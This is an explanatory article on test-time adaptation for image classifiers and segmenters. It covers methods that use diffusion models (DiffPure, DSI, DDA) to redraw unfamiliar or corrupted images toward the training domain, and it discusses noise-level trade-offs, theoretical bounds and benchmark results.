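# Test-time adaptation with generated images: mapping unfamiliar inputs back toward the training domain

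## What does it mean to adapt the input instead of the model?

Test-time adaptation adjusts a vision system to unfamiliar images while it is in use, without labels for those images or access to the original training data. Most methods adjust the model, but a smaller group changes the image instead. In these methods, a generative model redraws each unfamiliar image to look more like the training data, and the unchanged vision model makes its prediction from the redrawn version.

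ResNet-50, one of the most widely used image classifiers, picks the right label out of 1,000 for 76.6% of the validation photographs in ImageNet, the collection it was built to classify. In *Back to the Source*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran the same classifier on copies of those photographs with heavy artificial noise, blur, fog and similar damage. Its accuracy fell to 18.7%, although the objects in the pictures were the same. Newer architectures lost less accuracy, but even the best of the five classifiers they compared fell from 83.9% to 45.6%. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), who built the damaged test set, point out in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that snow, blur and pixelation do not confuse people in this way.

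### Source domain, target domain and shift

A model learns from images drawn from one distribution, the source domain. In use, it receives images from another, the target domain. Any difference between the two is called distribution shift. Its causes are often mundane. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) mentions X-ray images from a different acquisition system, dirt on the camera of an inspection line, and a car in a sandstorm.

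They also define the kind of shift that matters most here. Write $p(x)$ for how likely an image $x$ is to turn up, and $p(y\mid x)$ for the probability that its label is $y$. Covariate shift between a source $s$ and a target $t$ means that

$$p_s(x)\neq p_t(x)\quad\text{while}\quad p_s(y\mid x)=p_t(y\mid x).$$

Different pictures turn up, but any given picture would still deserve the same label.

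This definition covers two situations that call for different treatment: a change of appearance, where the scene is the same but its texture, colour, lighting or sharpness differs, and a change of content, where the picture shows different things. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected examples of both. They gathered paintings, embroideries and toys of objects that classifiers are normally given as photographs, which is mostly a change of appearance. They also trained classifiers on shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico and tested them on shopfronts in France, where the architecture and shop design differ. Error rates roughly doubled in France, and none of the training methods they tried helped much.

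A rough way to tell the cases apart is whether a source-domain picture of the same scene, with the same right answer, could exist. For a photograph with artificial fog, that picture is the photograph before someone added the fog. A French pharmacy has no North American original, and a generator would have to rebuild the shop to produce one. The distinction is not always clear. A pencil sketch of a strawberry, for example, has lost its colour, which is part of how people recognise a strawberry. Gao and colleagues concede that class and domain information are commonly entangled.

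### Two remedies

Let $f$ be the task model, meaning the classifier, detector, segmenter or robot policy whose output somebody wants, and let $x$ be a test image from the target domain. Weight updating replaces $f$ by an updated model $f'$ and computes $f'(x)$. Input adaptation keeps $f$ frozen and computes

$$f(G(x)),$$

where $G$ is a generative model and $G(x)$, the adapted image, is its attempt at a source-domain picture with the same content. The method of Gao and colleagues, diffusion-driven adaptation or DDA, is the reference example. It also hedges by averaging the predictions that $f$ makes on $x$ and on $G(x)$, a step known as self-ensembling.

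Adapting the input requires only the ability to run the task model $f$, without access to its gradients or weights. One generator can also serve several task models trained on the same source data. Gao and colleagues, for example, put a single diffusion model in front of all five of their classifiers without tuning it to any of them. A person can also inspect the adapted image and notice when the generator has turned one breed of dog into another, whereas changed weights are hard to interpret.

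The usual description of these methods slightly understates their need for source data. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) define "fully test-time adaptation" as adaptation using only the trained model and unlabelled test images. They have in mind a model whose maker distributes it without its data, for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit. DDA respects that limit during testing because its generator stands in for the missing data. But somebody with access to the source images must first have trained the generator and shared it. A user who received only a classifier can update its weights straight away, but must find a suitable generator before applying DDA.

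### How the standard weight-updating methods work

The simplest method concerns batch normalisation, a component of many image classifiers that rescales the signals inside the network. For each feature map (the grid of responses from one learned filter), it subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, and both come from the training set. Noise or fog alters these statistics, so the rescaled signals no longer have mean zero and variance one, as the later layers require. The remedy is to estimate the statistics afresh from test images. A handful of images gives a poor estimate, so Schneider and colleagues mix the old mean with the new one:

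$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t .$$

The method treats the variance in the same way. Here $n$ is the number of test images and $N$ is a "pseudo sample size" that sets how much weight the training statistics keep. A very large $N$ recovers the unadapted model, and $N=0$ discards the training statistics altogether. Adapting the statistics raised a ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over all levels of damage, from 39.2% to 48.6% with eight images at a time, and to 50.7% with statistics from all 50,000 images that shared a type and level of damage. The method computes no gradients and changes no learned weights.

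Tent goes one step further and does compute a gradient. Its objective is the entropy of the model's prediction,

$$H(\hat y)=-\sum_c p(\hat y_c)\log p(\hat y_c),$$

which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class and high when it spreads the probability over many. Wang and colleagues chose it because confident predictions are, on the whole, more often right. For each batch of test images Tent re-estimates the normalisation statistics, makes its predictions, and then takes one gradient step that lowers their entropy. The step touches only the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers, under 1% of the model. Because it comes after the prediction, it benefits the next batch, and the changes pile up for as long as images arrive. A single image would allow a trivial solution, with all the probability on whichever class was already ahead. Sharing the parameters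 across a batch is meant to prevent this. Low entropy is still no guarantee of a right answer, though. When Wang and colleagues moved a digit classifier from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, the error before adaptation was 71.3%, and Tent raised it to 79.8%.

MEMO gets by with one image. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, make several randomly altered copies $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_B$ of the test image, average the model's predictions over them, and minimise the entropy of that average:

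$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x_i),\qquad \ell(\theta;x)=H\big(\bar p(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

MEMO averages the predictions across copies before computing the entropy, and this order matters. Suppose the model predicts "cat" with probability 1 for one copy and "dog" with probability 1 for another. Each prediction has zero entropy, so the average of the entropies is already zero and can't be reduced. The average prediction is half cat and half dog, so its entropy is $\log 2$. Minimising this entropy pushes the model towards predictions that are both confident and consistent across the copies. MEMO takes one gradient step on all the model's parameters, predicts on the original image, and then restores the original weights before the next image. It is therefore episodic, meaning that it carries nothing over between inputs. DDA is also episodic, whereas Tent in its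 usual form is cumulative.

### Diffusion models

The generator $G$ in most recent work is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove Gaussian noise step by step. The standard formulation comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. It starts with a forward process that involves no learning. Take a clean image $x_0$ and, at each step $t$, shrink it slightly and add a little noise:

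$$x_t=\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1}+\sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon_t,\qquad \epsilon_t\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

Ho and colleagues used $T=1000$ steps, with $\beta_t$ rising in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02. Sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, so there is no need to go through the steps one by one. With $\alpha_t=1-\beta_t$ and $\bar\alpha_t=\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_t$, the noisy image at any step follows directly from the clean one:

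$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

The two square roots are the weights on the image and the noise in $x_t$. Under the schedule above, they are about 0.89 and 0.46 at $t=150$, and 0.28 and 0.96 at $t=500$. By $t=1000$ the weight on the image is below 0.01, so $x_t is practically all noise. Much of input adaptation depends on the noise level, which is set by the choice of $t$ in this formula.

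Training uses the closed form. Ho and colleagues draw a training image, a random step and random noise, form $x_t$, and train a network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ to predict the noise, with the squared error $\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$ as the loss. The trained network then makes it possible to run the process backwards. Each reverse step subtracts part of the predicted noise and adds back a small amount of fresh noise $z$:

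$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

The constant $\sigma_t$ is fixed in advance, and the last step adds no noise. Starting from pure noise and repeating this step a thousand times produces a new image that resembles the training images.

One more formula recurs in the methods for input adaptation. At any point on the way down, the closed form can be solved for the clean image, with the predicted noise in place of the true noise:

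$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

$\hat x_0$ is the model's running estimate of the final denoised image. When Ho and colleagues displayed it during generation, large-scale features appeared first and details last. Guidance, which corrects each denoising step to pull the result toward a stated goal, often uses this estimate. DDA, for instance, compares the test image with $\hat x_0$ instead of the noisy $x_t$ so that the correction does not conflict with the denoising.

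Some later models predict the clean image instead of the noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats the two predictions as mathematically equivalent, since the closed form lets us compute either one from the other given $x_t$. But the two may not train equally well. In early experiments, Ho and colleagues got worse samples when they predicted the clean image.

The reverse process in these formulas does not have to start from pure noise. Input adaptation sets $x_0$ to the test image, adds noise up to some intermediate level and denoises from there. This differs from training, where $x_0$ was always a source image.

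### Tests and measures

The damaged photographs in the opening example come from ImageNet-C, the most common test in this literature. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity, producing 75 versions of the set. The types fall under noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, and most imitate flaws found in real photographs. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, motion blur comes from a moving camera, and frost comes from ice crystals on a lens. The benchmark's rules forbid training on its images and discourage training on the same corruptions.

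The basic measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's most probable class is correct. Hendrycks and Dietterich also proposed the mean corruption error, or mCE. For each of 15 corruptions, it divides the sum of the model's error rates over five severities by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network, and then averages the ratios. A ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, so its errors are on average about three quarters of AlexNet's. Lower mCE is better, and the similarity between this figure and the ResNet-50's 76.6% accuracy on clean images is a coincidence.

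Accuracy figures from different papers are comparable only when both the corruption severity and the starting model match. Gao and colleagues report accuracy at the most severe level only, where an unadapted ResNet-50 scores 18.7%. Schneider and colleagues average over all five levels, which gives an unadapted ResNet-50 a score of 39.2%.

ImageNet-R tests a change of style. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including cartoons, origami, tattoos, sculptures and video-game graphics. These images are deliberately outside the source domain, since ImageNet's annotators were told to collect only photographs. A ResNet-50 has an error rate of 7.9% on ordinary ImageNet images of those 200 classes and 63.9% on the renditions. Unlike the corrupted images in ImageNet-C, the renditions have no original photographs to compare with the adapted images.

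Work on driving scenes mostly uses segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The usual source domain is Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from mainly German cities in daylight and fair weather. The targets are ACDC, which contains driving scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night, and Dark Zurich, which contains street scenes at night. ACDC pairs each adverse image with a view of roughly the same place in normal conditions, although the traffic will differ between the two.

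The measure for segmentation is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For one class, count the pixels that the model labelled correctly (TP), those it wrongly gave to the class (FP) and those it missed (FN), and compute

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}.$$

The mIoU averages over classes, so poles count as much as the road despite covering a tiny part of the picture. A generator that smooths away thin objects can therefore lower the score without much visible harm. Object detection uses mean average precision, or mAP. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box by more than a set threshold. Varying the confidence cut-off gives a curve of the share of predicted boxes that are correct against the share of true objects found. Average precision is the area under this curve, and mAP averages it over classes. Some benchmarks also average over several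 overlap thresholds.

### History, and the place of input adaptation among test-time methods

Early methods trained a translator between two domains that were both known in advance. CyCADA (2018), a standard example, translates between source and target with CycleGAN, an image-to-image network that needs images from each domain but no matched pairs. Similar translators turn night scenes into day scenes or help a robot move from simulation to reality. Each new target requires its own images and its own training run, so this approach can't handle a shift that nobody foresaw. Work in 2022 and 2023 removed that requirement by training the generator on source data alone, so that a single diffusion model could serve all targets. DiffPure did this to remove perturbations added by an attacker, which is called purification, and DDA did it for natural corruptions. Since 2025, some researchers have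 replaced the source-trained generator with a general image editor that follows a text instruction.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) sorts test-time methods by what they change: the input, a small part of the parameters (re-estimated batch normalisation and Tent), small added modules such as prompts and adapters, the backbone or the whole model (MEMO), or an external memory. The input category includes DDA, along with GDA, which extends guided diffusion to broader kinds of shift, and SDA, which also prepares the task model for generated images in advance. It also includes methods that don't use a generative model, such as Lens, which adjusts the sensor settings before the camera takes the picture, and TF-Cal, which recalibrates the image's frequency content.

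Input adaptation fits Niu and colleagues' definition of test-time learning a little awkwardly. They count a method as test-time learning only if information from the test data changes some writable state, and the input can be such a state. But they exclude the intermediate images on a predefined denoising path, unless feedback obtained during testing steers them. DDA qualifies because its guidance steers each step toward the test image. Plain noising and denoising is harder to classify, although it also computes $f(G(x))$ with $f$ frozen.

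Niu and colleagues advise choosing the smallest change that captures the expected shift and avoiding lasting changes to a model when the feedback is unreliable. Input adaptation fits this advice because it leaves the task model unchanged and, in an episodic method, an error on one image cannot affect the next. They recommend it when the model's parameters are inaccessible and the corruption is recoverable. The drawbacks they name are the delay from repeated sampling and the risk that the generator removes something the task model needs.

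## How does adding noise and then removing it move an image toward the training domain?

Input adaptation has to find an image that could belong to the source domain and shows the same thing as the test image. An older approach searches for this image using a generator trained on source images to turn a latent code, which is a short list of numbers, into a source-like image. For each test image, the method adjusts the code until the generator's output is as close to the test image as possible, then gives that output to the task model in place of the test image.

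Pandey, AP and colleagues (2020), in *Target-Independent Domain Adaptation for WBC Classification using Generative Latent Search*, did this for microscope images of white blood cells. Their generator was a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a code, here 64 numbers, and rebuilds the image from it. They ran gradient descent on the code and measured closeness by structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and structure. A ResNet-50 trained on images from one camera correctly classified 42.7% of images from a second camera, and 76.2% when those images were replaced with their generated "closest clones". *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation of NIR Images* (2020) applies the same search to segmenting near-infrared images.

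The blood-cell paper also offers a proof that a close enough clone exists, because the nearest source sample converges to the test image as the number of samples grows. But a perfect copy would mislead the classifier just as the original does. The search seems to help because the generator can't reproduce everything in the test image, and what it misses includes some of the look of the wrong camera.

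Pandey, Raman and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization on Unseen Domains via Inference-time Label-Preserving Target Projections*, moved the search from images to features, the internal representations on which a classifier bases its decision. They first train a feature extractor so that images with the same label lie close together, whichever source domain they come from. Then they train a VAE on the source features, whose decoder $G$ turns a random vector $u$ into a plausible source feature. For a test image with feature $z_t$, they solve

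$$u^*=\arg\min_u\left[1-\frac{z_t\cdot G(u)}{\lVert z_t\rVert\,\lVert G(u)\rVert}\right]$$

and classify $G(u^*)$. No adapted image ever appears, but the logic is the same.

The paper bounds the error rate by the sum of two terms, the rate at which the classifier misclassifies the projected feature and the rate at which the projection has a different true label from the test image. The first should be small if the projection lands among the source features. The second is small only if closeness implies a shared label, which the paper states as the method's implicit assumption. Any method that computes $f(G(x))$ can fail in these two ways.

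The two terms also conflict during the search. If it stops too early, the projection may not share the test image's label, and if it stops too late, the projection can end up in an improbable region of the source features. Pandey and colleagues stop at the "elbow" of the loss curve, where its second derivative is largest. They tested this on PACS, which contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. They trained on three of the styles and tested on the fourth. Average accuracy with a ResNet-50 rose from 81.2% to 90.2%.

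Some of that gain comes from the better features, but the projection seems to contribute more. With sketches as the only training domain, accuracy on photographs was 29.9% for the plain classifier, 33.8% with the new features alone, 50.4% with the projection alone and 53.8% with both. On a second benchmark, adaptation with the VAE raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.5%, while using the nearest real training example instead raised it only to 73.3%.

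### Noise in place of a search

Diffusion models make the search unnecessary. Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, turned rough coloured strokes into realistic pictures by adding noise to the strokes and letting a diffusion model remove it. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, put the same step in front of a classifier to purify attacked images. Their method, DiffPure, works as follows:

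1. Choose a noise level $t^*$, well short of the final step $T$.
2. Mix the test image $x$ with Gaussian noise in a single step, using the closed form of the forward process, to get the noisy image $x_{t^*}$.
3. Run the reverse process from $t^*$ down to 0.
4. Give the result to the unchanged classifier.

Nie and colleagues measure time from 0 to 1 and use $t^*=0.15$ on ImageNet, which corresponds to step 150 of 1,000. To see how much noise this is, divide $x_{t^*}$ by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}$, the weight on the image. What remains is the original image plus noise with standard deviation

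$$\tau=\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_{t^*}}{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}}.$$

Under the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the noise level $\tau$ is about 0.5 at step 150 and about 3.4 at step 500, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. At step 150, fine texture disappears in the noise while the broad layout stays visible. The denoiser must supply new texture, and it has learned texture only from source images.

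### Why the two domains draw together

Let $p_t$ be the distribution of source images after noising to level $t$, and $q_t$ the same for target images. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)=\int p_t(x)\log\frac{p_t(x)}{q_t(x)}\,dx,$$

is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as samples from $p_t$ become easier to tell from samples of $q_t$. Nie and colleagues prove that it never increases with the noise level. Its rate of change is

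$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)=-\tfrac12\,\beta(t)\;\mathbb E_{x\sim p_t}\big\lVert\nabla\log p_t(x)-\nabla\log q_t(x)\big\rVert^2\le 0,$$

where $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which the process adds noise at time $t$. The gradient $\nabla\log p_t(x)$, known as the score, points in the direction in which $x$ becomes more probable under $p_t$. The right-hand side is minus a positive number times an average of squares, so it can't be positive. It is zero only when the two distributions already coincide.

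The proof applies the equation for how a probability density changes under the forward process to both distributions, then integrates by parts. It assumes that both densities are smooth and fall quickly toward zero far from the data. Nie and colleagues state the result for attacked images, but the proof uses no property of the attack, so it also covers fog, darkness or a change from photographs to cartoons.

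There is also a simple reason to expect it. If we apply the same random operation to two groups of images, the groups can't become easier to tell apart. Denoising is such an operation too. An ideal reverse process turns $p_{t^*}$ back into the source distribution $p$. Applied to $q_{t^*}$, it produces some distribution $\omega$ of adapted images, and therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\omega)\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(p_{t^*}\,\|\,q_{t^*})\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

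As a group, the adapted images are guaranteed to be no farther from the source domain than the test images were, and adding more noise lowers this limit on their distance.

### The same noise erases the label

But the theorem holds for any two distributions, including source images of cats ($p$) and source images of dogs ($q$). Their divergence also falls as the noise increases. With enough noise, a cat and a dog look the same, and the denoiser may turn either into the other.

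Nie and colleagues give a second result that points this way. If $x$ is the clean image, $\delta$ the perturbation and $\hat x$ the purified image, then with high probability

$$\lVert\hat x-x\rVert\;\le\;\lVert\delta\rVert+\tau\,C_\delta+\gamma\,C_s .$$

Here $\gamma$ is half the total noise rate up to $t^*$, $C_s$ comes from an assumed limit on the size of the estimated score, and $C_\delta$ depends on the number of pixels and on the probability with which the bound should hold. The last two terms grow with the noise, so a large $t^*$ can leave the result far from the clean image. The bound doesn't account for the removal of $\delta$ and is smallest with no noise at all, so it supports limiting the noise but doesn't show why adding some helps.

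In DiffPure's experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.0% to 89.0% and raised accuracy under one attack from 77.4% to 81.4%. The best $t^*$ for CIFAR-10 was between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack. For larger perturbations of face photographs, the experiments used 0.4 and 0.5. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 67.8% of clean images that had first been processed with DiffPure, about nine points below the network's usual accuracy.

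Natural shifts are often larger than an attacker's perturbation, which is usually tiny. Gao and colleagues tried plain noising and denoising, at step 150, on the most severe level of ImageNet-C. Accuracy fell for all five of their classifiers, from 18.7% to 16.8% for the ResNet-50 and from 45.6% to 32.7% for the strongest. Losing image content evidently hurt accuracy more than removing the corruption helped, which is why DDA adds guidance.

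The kind of change matters as well as its size. Because the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, it hides fine patterns long before broad ones. Suppose a camera brightens a whole image by 0.1, and we add noise with standard deviation 0.5. The noise hides the brightening at any single pixel, but the noise averaged over a patch of 100 by 100 pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.005, a twentieth of the brightening. The denoiser can still detect the brightening and may well preserve it. Nie and colleagues list colour-related corruptions among the things DiffPure can't handle.

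### A bound for shifted domains

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution Shift Inversion for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, applied noising and denoising to changes of style, such as from photographs to sketches. The analysis behind their method, DSI, considers a mixture $(1-\alpha)X'+\alpha\epsilon$ of a target image $X'$ and Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, where $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is the share of noise. They feed this mixture into the reverse process and call the distribution of the outputs $\omega$. Their Theorem 1 is

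$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\omega)\;\le\;\mathcal J_{SM}+\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,\rho)+\mathcal F(\alpha).$$

$\mathcal J_{SM}$ is the diffusion model's training loss, a weighted average of its squared error in estimating the score of noised source images. Better training reduces it. $\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,\rho)$ is the gap between fully noised source images and the pure Gaussian noise $\rho$ from which generation normally starts, and it shrinks toward zero as the forward process gets longer. Only $\mathcal F(\alpha)$ depends on the target domain. It reflects how far the mixture still differs from pure noise and goes to zero as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

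The theorem's guarantee is therefore strongest when almost nothing of the test image is left. At $\alpha=1$ the generator receives pure noise and produces a random source image. The outputs match the source domain as well as the diffusion model allows, but they are unrelated to the test images. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional example in which full noise removes all label information. When they gave the diffusion model the shifted points without adding noise, its behaviour was uncontrollable because it had not been trained on such inputs.

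A bound on distributions can't rule out such errors, because it compares two collections of images without accounting for which output came from which input. For example, if a source domain were half cats and half dogs, a generator could turn every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat. The outputs would match the source distribution exactly, with zero divergence, but every label would be wrong.

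Even for collections of images, the bound is looser than it may appear. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\omega)$ averages over source images, so it mainly penalises outputs that fail to cover the source domain. If a tenth of the outputs resembled nothing in the source domain and the rest matched the source distribution exactly, the divergence would be only $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.1.

### A two-coordinate example

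To illustrate the trade-off, let an "image" consist of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let the label $y$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the source domain, $x_1$ is normally distributed with mean $2y$ and standard deviation 0.5, and $x_2$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, so only $x_1$ contains information about the label. The classifier predicts the sign of $x_1+x_2$, which is almost always correct on source inputs.

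The test input (−2, 3) has the true label −1. Its first coordinate is typical of its class, but the second has shifted from 0 to 3. The coordinates sum to +1, so the classifier mislabels the input.

Add noise with standard deviation $\tau$ to both coordinates, and pass the result to an ideal denoiser. This is one that draws from the exact distribution of source inputs, given the noisy values. For the second coordinate, it shrinks the noisy value toward 0, so that on average

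$$x_2\;\to\;3\cdot\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2+\tau^2}.$$

With $\tau=0.05$, the second coordinate is 2.4. The first coordinate stays near −2, so the sum is about +0.4 and the answer is still wrong. With $\tau=1$, the second coordinate is about 0.03, and the shift is almost gone.

The first coordinate is where the label can change. If its noisy value is $z$, the ideal denoiser returns an input of class +1 with probability

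$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-4z/(0.25+\tau^2)\big)}.$$

Averaging this over the noise gives a chance of a flipped label of about 4% at $\tau=1$ and about 34% at $\tau=3$. A level between the extremes, $\tau=0.3$, works almost perfectly. The second coordinate drops to 0.3 and the sum is about −1.7, while the first coordinate almost never changes class.

If the shift instead moves the other coordinate, $x_1$, from −2 to 1, the test input is (1, 0) and its true label is again −1. At $\tau=1$ the denoiser moves this input to the wrong class about 81% of the time, even though the denoiser is still ideal. Among source inputs with a first coordinate of 1, the odds of class +1 are almost nine million to one, and the denoiser cannot tell from the input that it has been shifted.

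| Noise level $\tau$ | KL between the domains | KL between the classes | Wrong answers for (−2, 3) | Wrong answers for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 450 | 32 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 360 | 31.7 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.3 | 45 | 23.5 | nearly 0% | over 99% |
| 1 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 4% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 34% | 58% |

The second column compares the source domain with a target domain in which $x_2$ centres on 3 with the same spread. The third compares the two classes within the source domain. The values in both columns fall as the noise rises, as the theorem requires. For (−2, 3), there is a useful range of noise levels because the second column falls much sooner than the third. For (1, 0), no level helps, since extra noise only turns a wrong answer into a nearly random one. Whether a real shift resembles the first case or the second depends on the shift, not on the noise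 level.

### Choosing the noise level for each image

Test images differ in how far they lie from the source domain, so a single noise level will be too low for some and too high for others. DSI chooses the level image by image and uses the classifier's confidence as a signal. It needs a list of increasing noise levels and a confidence threshold $k$, and proceeds as follows:

1. Classify the original test image and keep the prediction.
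2. Add noise to the original image at the lowest level on the list, and denoise it.
3. Classify the adapted image, and average the result with the prediction for the original.
4. If the highest class probability in the average exceeds $k$, accept the answer. Otherwise return to the original image and repeat with the next noise level.
5. If no level passes the threshold, accept the last answer.

When the training data come from several source domains, Yu and colleagues train a separate diffusion model on each, because a single model for the mixture learned more slowly and tended to generate only the easy domains. Each diffusion model produces an adapted image, and step 3 averages over all of them. An image that passes at the first level takes relatively little computation, while a difficult one requires a new denoising run at every level.

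In the two-coordinate example, confidence corresponds to the distance of $x_1+x_2$ from zero. For (−2, 3), denoising at $\tau=0.05$ lowers the sum from +1 to +0.4, which is close enough to zero that a sensible threshold would reject the answer. At $\tau=0.3$ the sum is −1.7, and the rule accepts a correct answer. For (1, 0), the sum rises from +1 to about 1.3 at $\tau=0.3$ and about 1.9 in the wrong cases at $\tau=1$, so the rule becomes more confident but stays wrong. Confidence can indicate that an input now looks like a source input, but not that it has kept its label.

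Yu and colleagues added DSI to ten existing training methods, most of them designed to make classifiers robust to new domains. On both PACS and Office-Home, which has 65 classes of everyday objects, they trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. The average gain was 2.26 points, with 3.68 on PACS and 0.84 on Office-Home. They suggest that labels are harder to preserve when there are more classes. In a second test on PACS, they trained four methods on one style at a time and tested on the other three. The gains in their results average 2.28 points, although they state 2.42 in the text.

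The gains varied widely around these averages. With three training styles, accuracy rose by 8.5 points on sketches, from a low base, and by 0.8 points on photographs, from about 94%. Across styles and classes, 5.5% of the correct predictions became wrong and 28.2% of the wrong ones became right, so the method helps when there are many errors to correct. At those average rates, it would raise accuracy only from a starting point below roughly 84%, but the gain on photographs shows that the rates vary.

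The largest gain came from an artificial test, CdSprites-5, in which a classifier must tell two shapes apart. Colour goes with shape in the training images but not in the test images. Ordinary training gave 47.5% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing, and DSI raised this to 89.4%. For almost all test images, the diffusion model kept the shape and changed the colour to one that went with it in training. It could have kept the colour and changed the shape instead, which would have made the results worse. Two of the ten training methods stayed below 50% even with DSI.

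These results call for caution because Yu and colleagues tuned each method's settings by its accuracy on the test domain, which requires labels that a user would not have. In a smaller comparison on PACS with a different classifier, two methods each gained about 1.2 points when settings were chosen by accuracy on the training domains, and 1.1 and 0.8 points when they were chosen on the test domain. The use of test labels therefore does not seem to explain the larger gains in the main experiment.

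Part of the benefit comes from averaging the predictions for the original and generated images. When Yu and colleagues tested on cartoons using only the predictions for generated images, accuracy was comparable to that of the unadapted classifier. It improved once they included the original image's prediction in the average. The gain also depends on the confidence measure. For an ordinarily trained classifier on PACS, a measure based on likelihood gave a gain of 4.1 points, compared with 0.8 for one based on divergence from a uniform prediction.

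The theory assumes a diffusion model trained only on the source domain. Yu and colleagues trained one from scratch for CdSprites-5, but for the other datasets they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a general image generator trained on a very large collection of web images. Such a collection includes many sketches, cartoons and paintings, so the styles that were new to the classifier were probably not new to the generator. The gains on PACS and Office-Home may therefore not carry over to a generator trained only on the source domain.

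## How is the content kept while the appearance changes?

Plain denoising cannot recover content that the noise has hidden. Guidance supplies the missing information by comparing the image being generated with the test image or another reference at each step and correcting part of the difference. Published methods differ mainly in what they compare: coarse layout, features inside a neural network, a text description of the style, or the task model's own predictions.

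### DDA step by step

Gao and colleagues use an unconditional diffusion model, which generates images without a class label or caption as input. Write $x_0$ for the test image and mark generated images with a superscript $g$. DDA runs as follows:

1. Add noise to $x_0$ in one jump, up to a chosen step $N$, and take the result as the starting image $x_N^g$.
2. Take one ordinary reverse step from $x_t^g$, ignoring the test image. This gives a proposal, $\hat x_{t-1}^g$.
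3. From the same $x_t^g$ and the noise predicted in it, compute $\hat x_0^g$, the running estimate of the clean image.
4. Shift the proposal so that coarse versions of the estimate and the test image agree better:
$$x_{t-1}^g=\hat x_{t-1}^g-w\,\nabla_{x_t}\big\lVert\phi_D(x_0)-\phi_D(\hat x_0^g)\big\rVert_2 .$$
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise remains, and return $x_0^g$.

The function $\phi_D$ is a low-pass filter that shrinks an image by a factor $D$ and enlarges it again, which removes fine detail and keeps the broad layout. With the default $D=4$, a 256 by 256 pixel image is reduced to 64 by 64 before it is enlarged. The size of the correction is set by $w$, which is 6 by default. The gradient in step 4 is taken with respect to $x_t^g$, but Gao and colleagues apply it to the proposal one step later. This approximation saves an extra reverse step.

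Step 4 uses the clean estimate rather than comparing the noisy image $x_t^g$ with an equally noisy copy of the test image, because those two images would contain different random noise. At step 150 of the standard schedule, the noise has a weight of 0.46. Averaging over blocks of 4 by 4 pixels leaves about 0.12 in each image and about 0.16 in their difference, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. The correction would then push the generated image toward a particular noise pattern, which the next denoising step would remove. The clean estimate avoids most of this problem. It also suits a coarse comparison, because large-scale features appear in it first.

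### What passes through the filter

Suppose the test image is the sum of an undamaged image $s$ and some damage $c$. The filter is linear, so

$$\phi_D(x_0)=\phi_D(s)+\phi_D(c),$$

and the guidance pulls the result toward both terms. Whether it helps depends on how much of the damage survives the filter.

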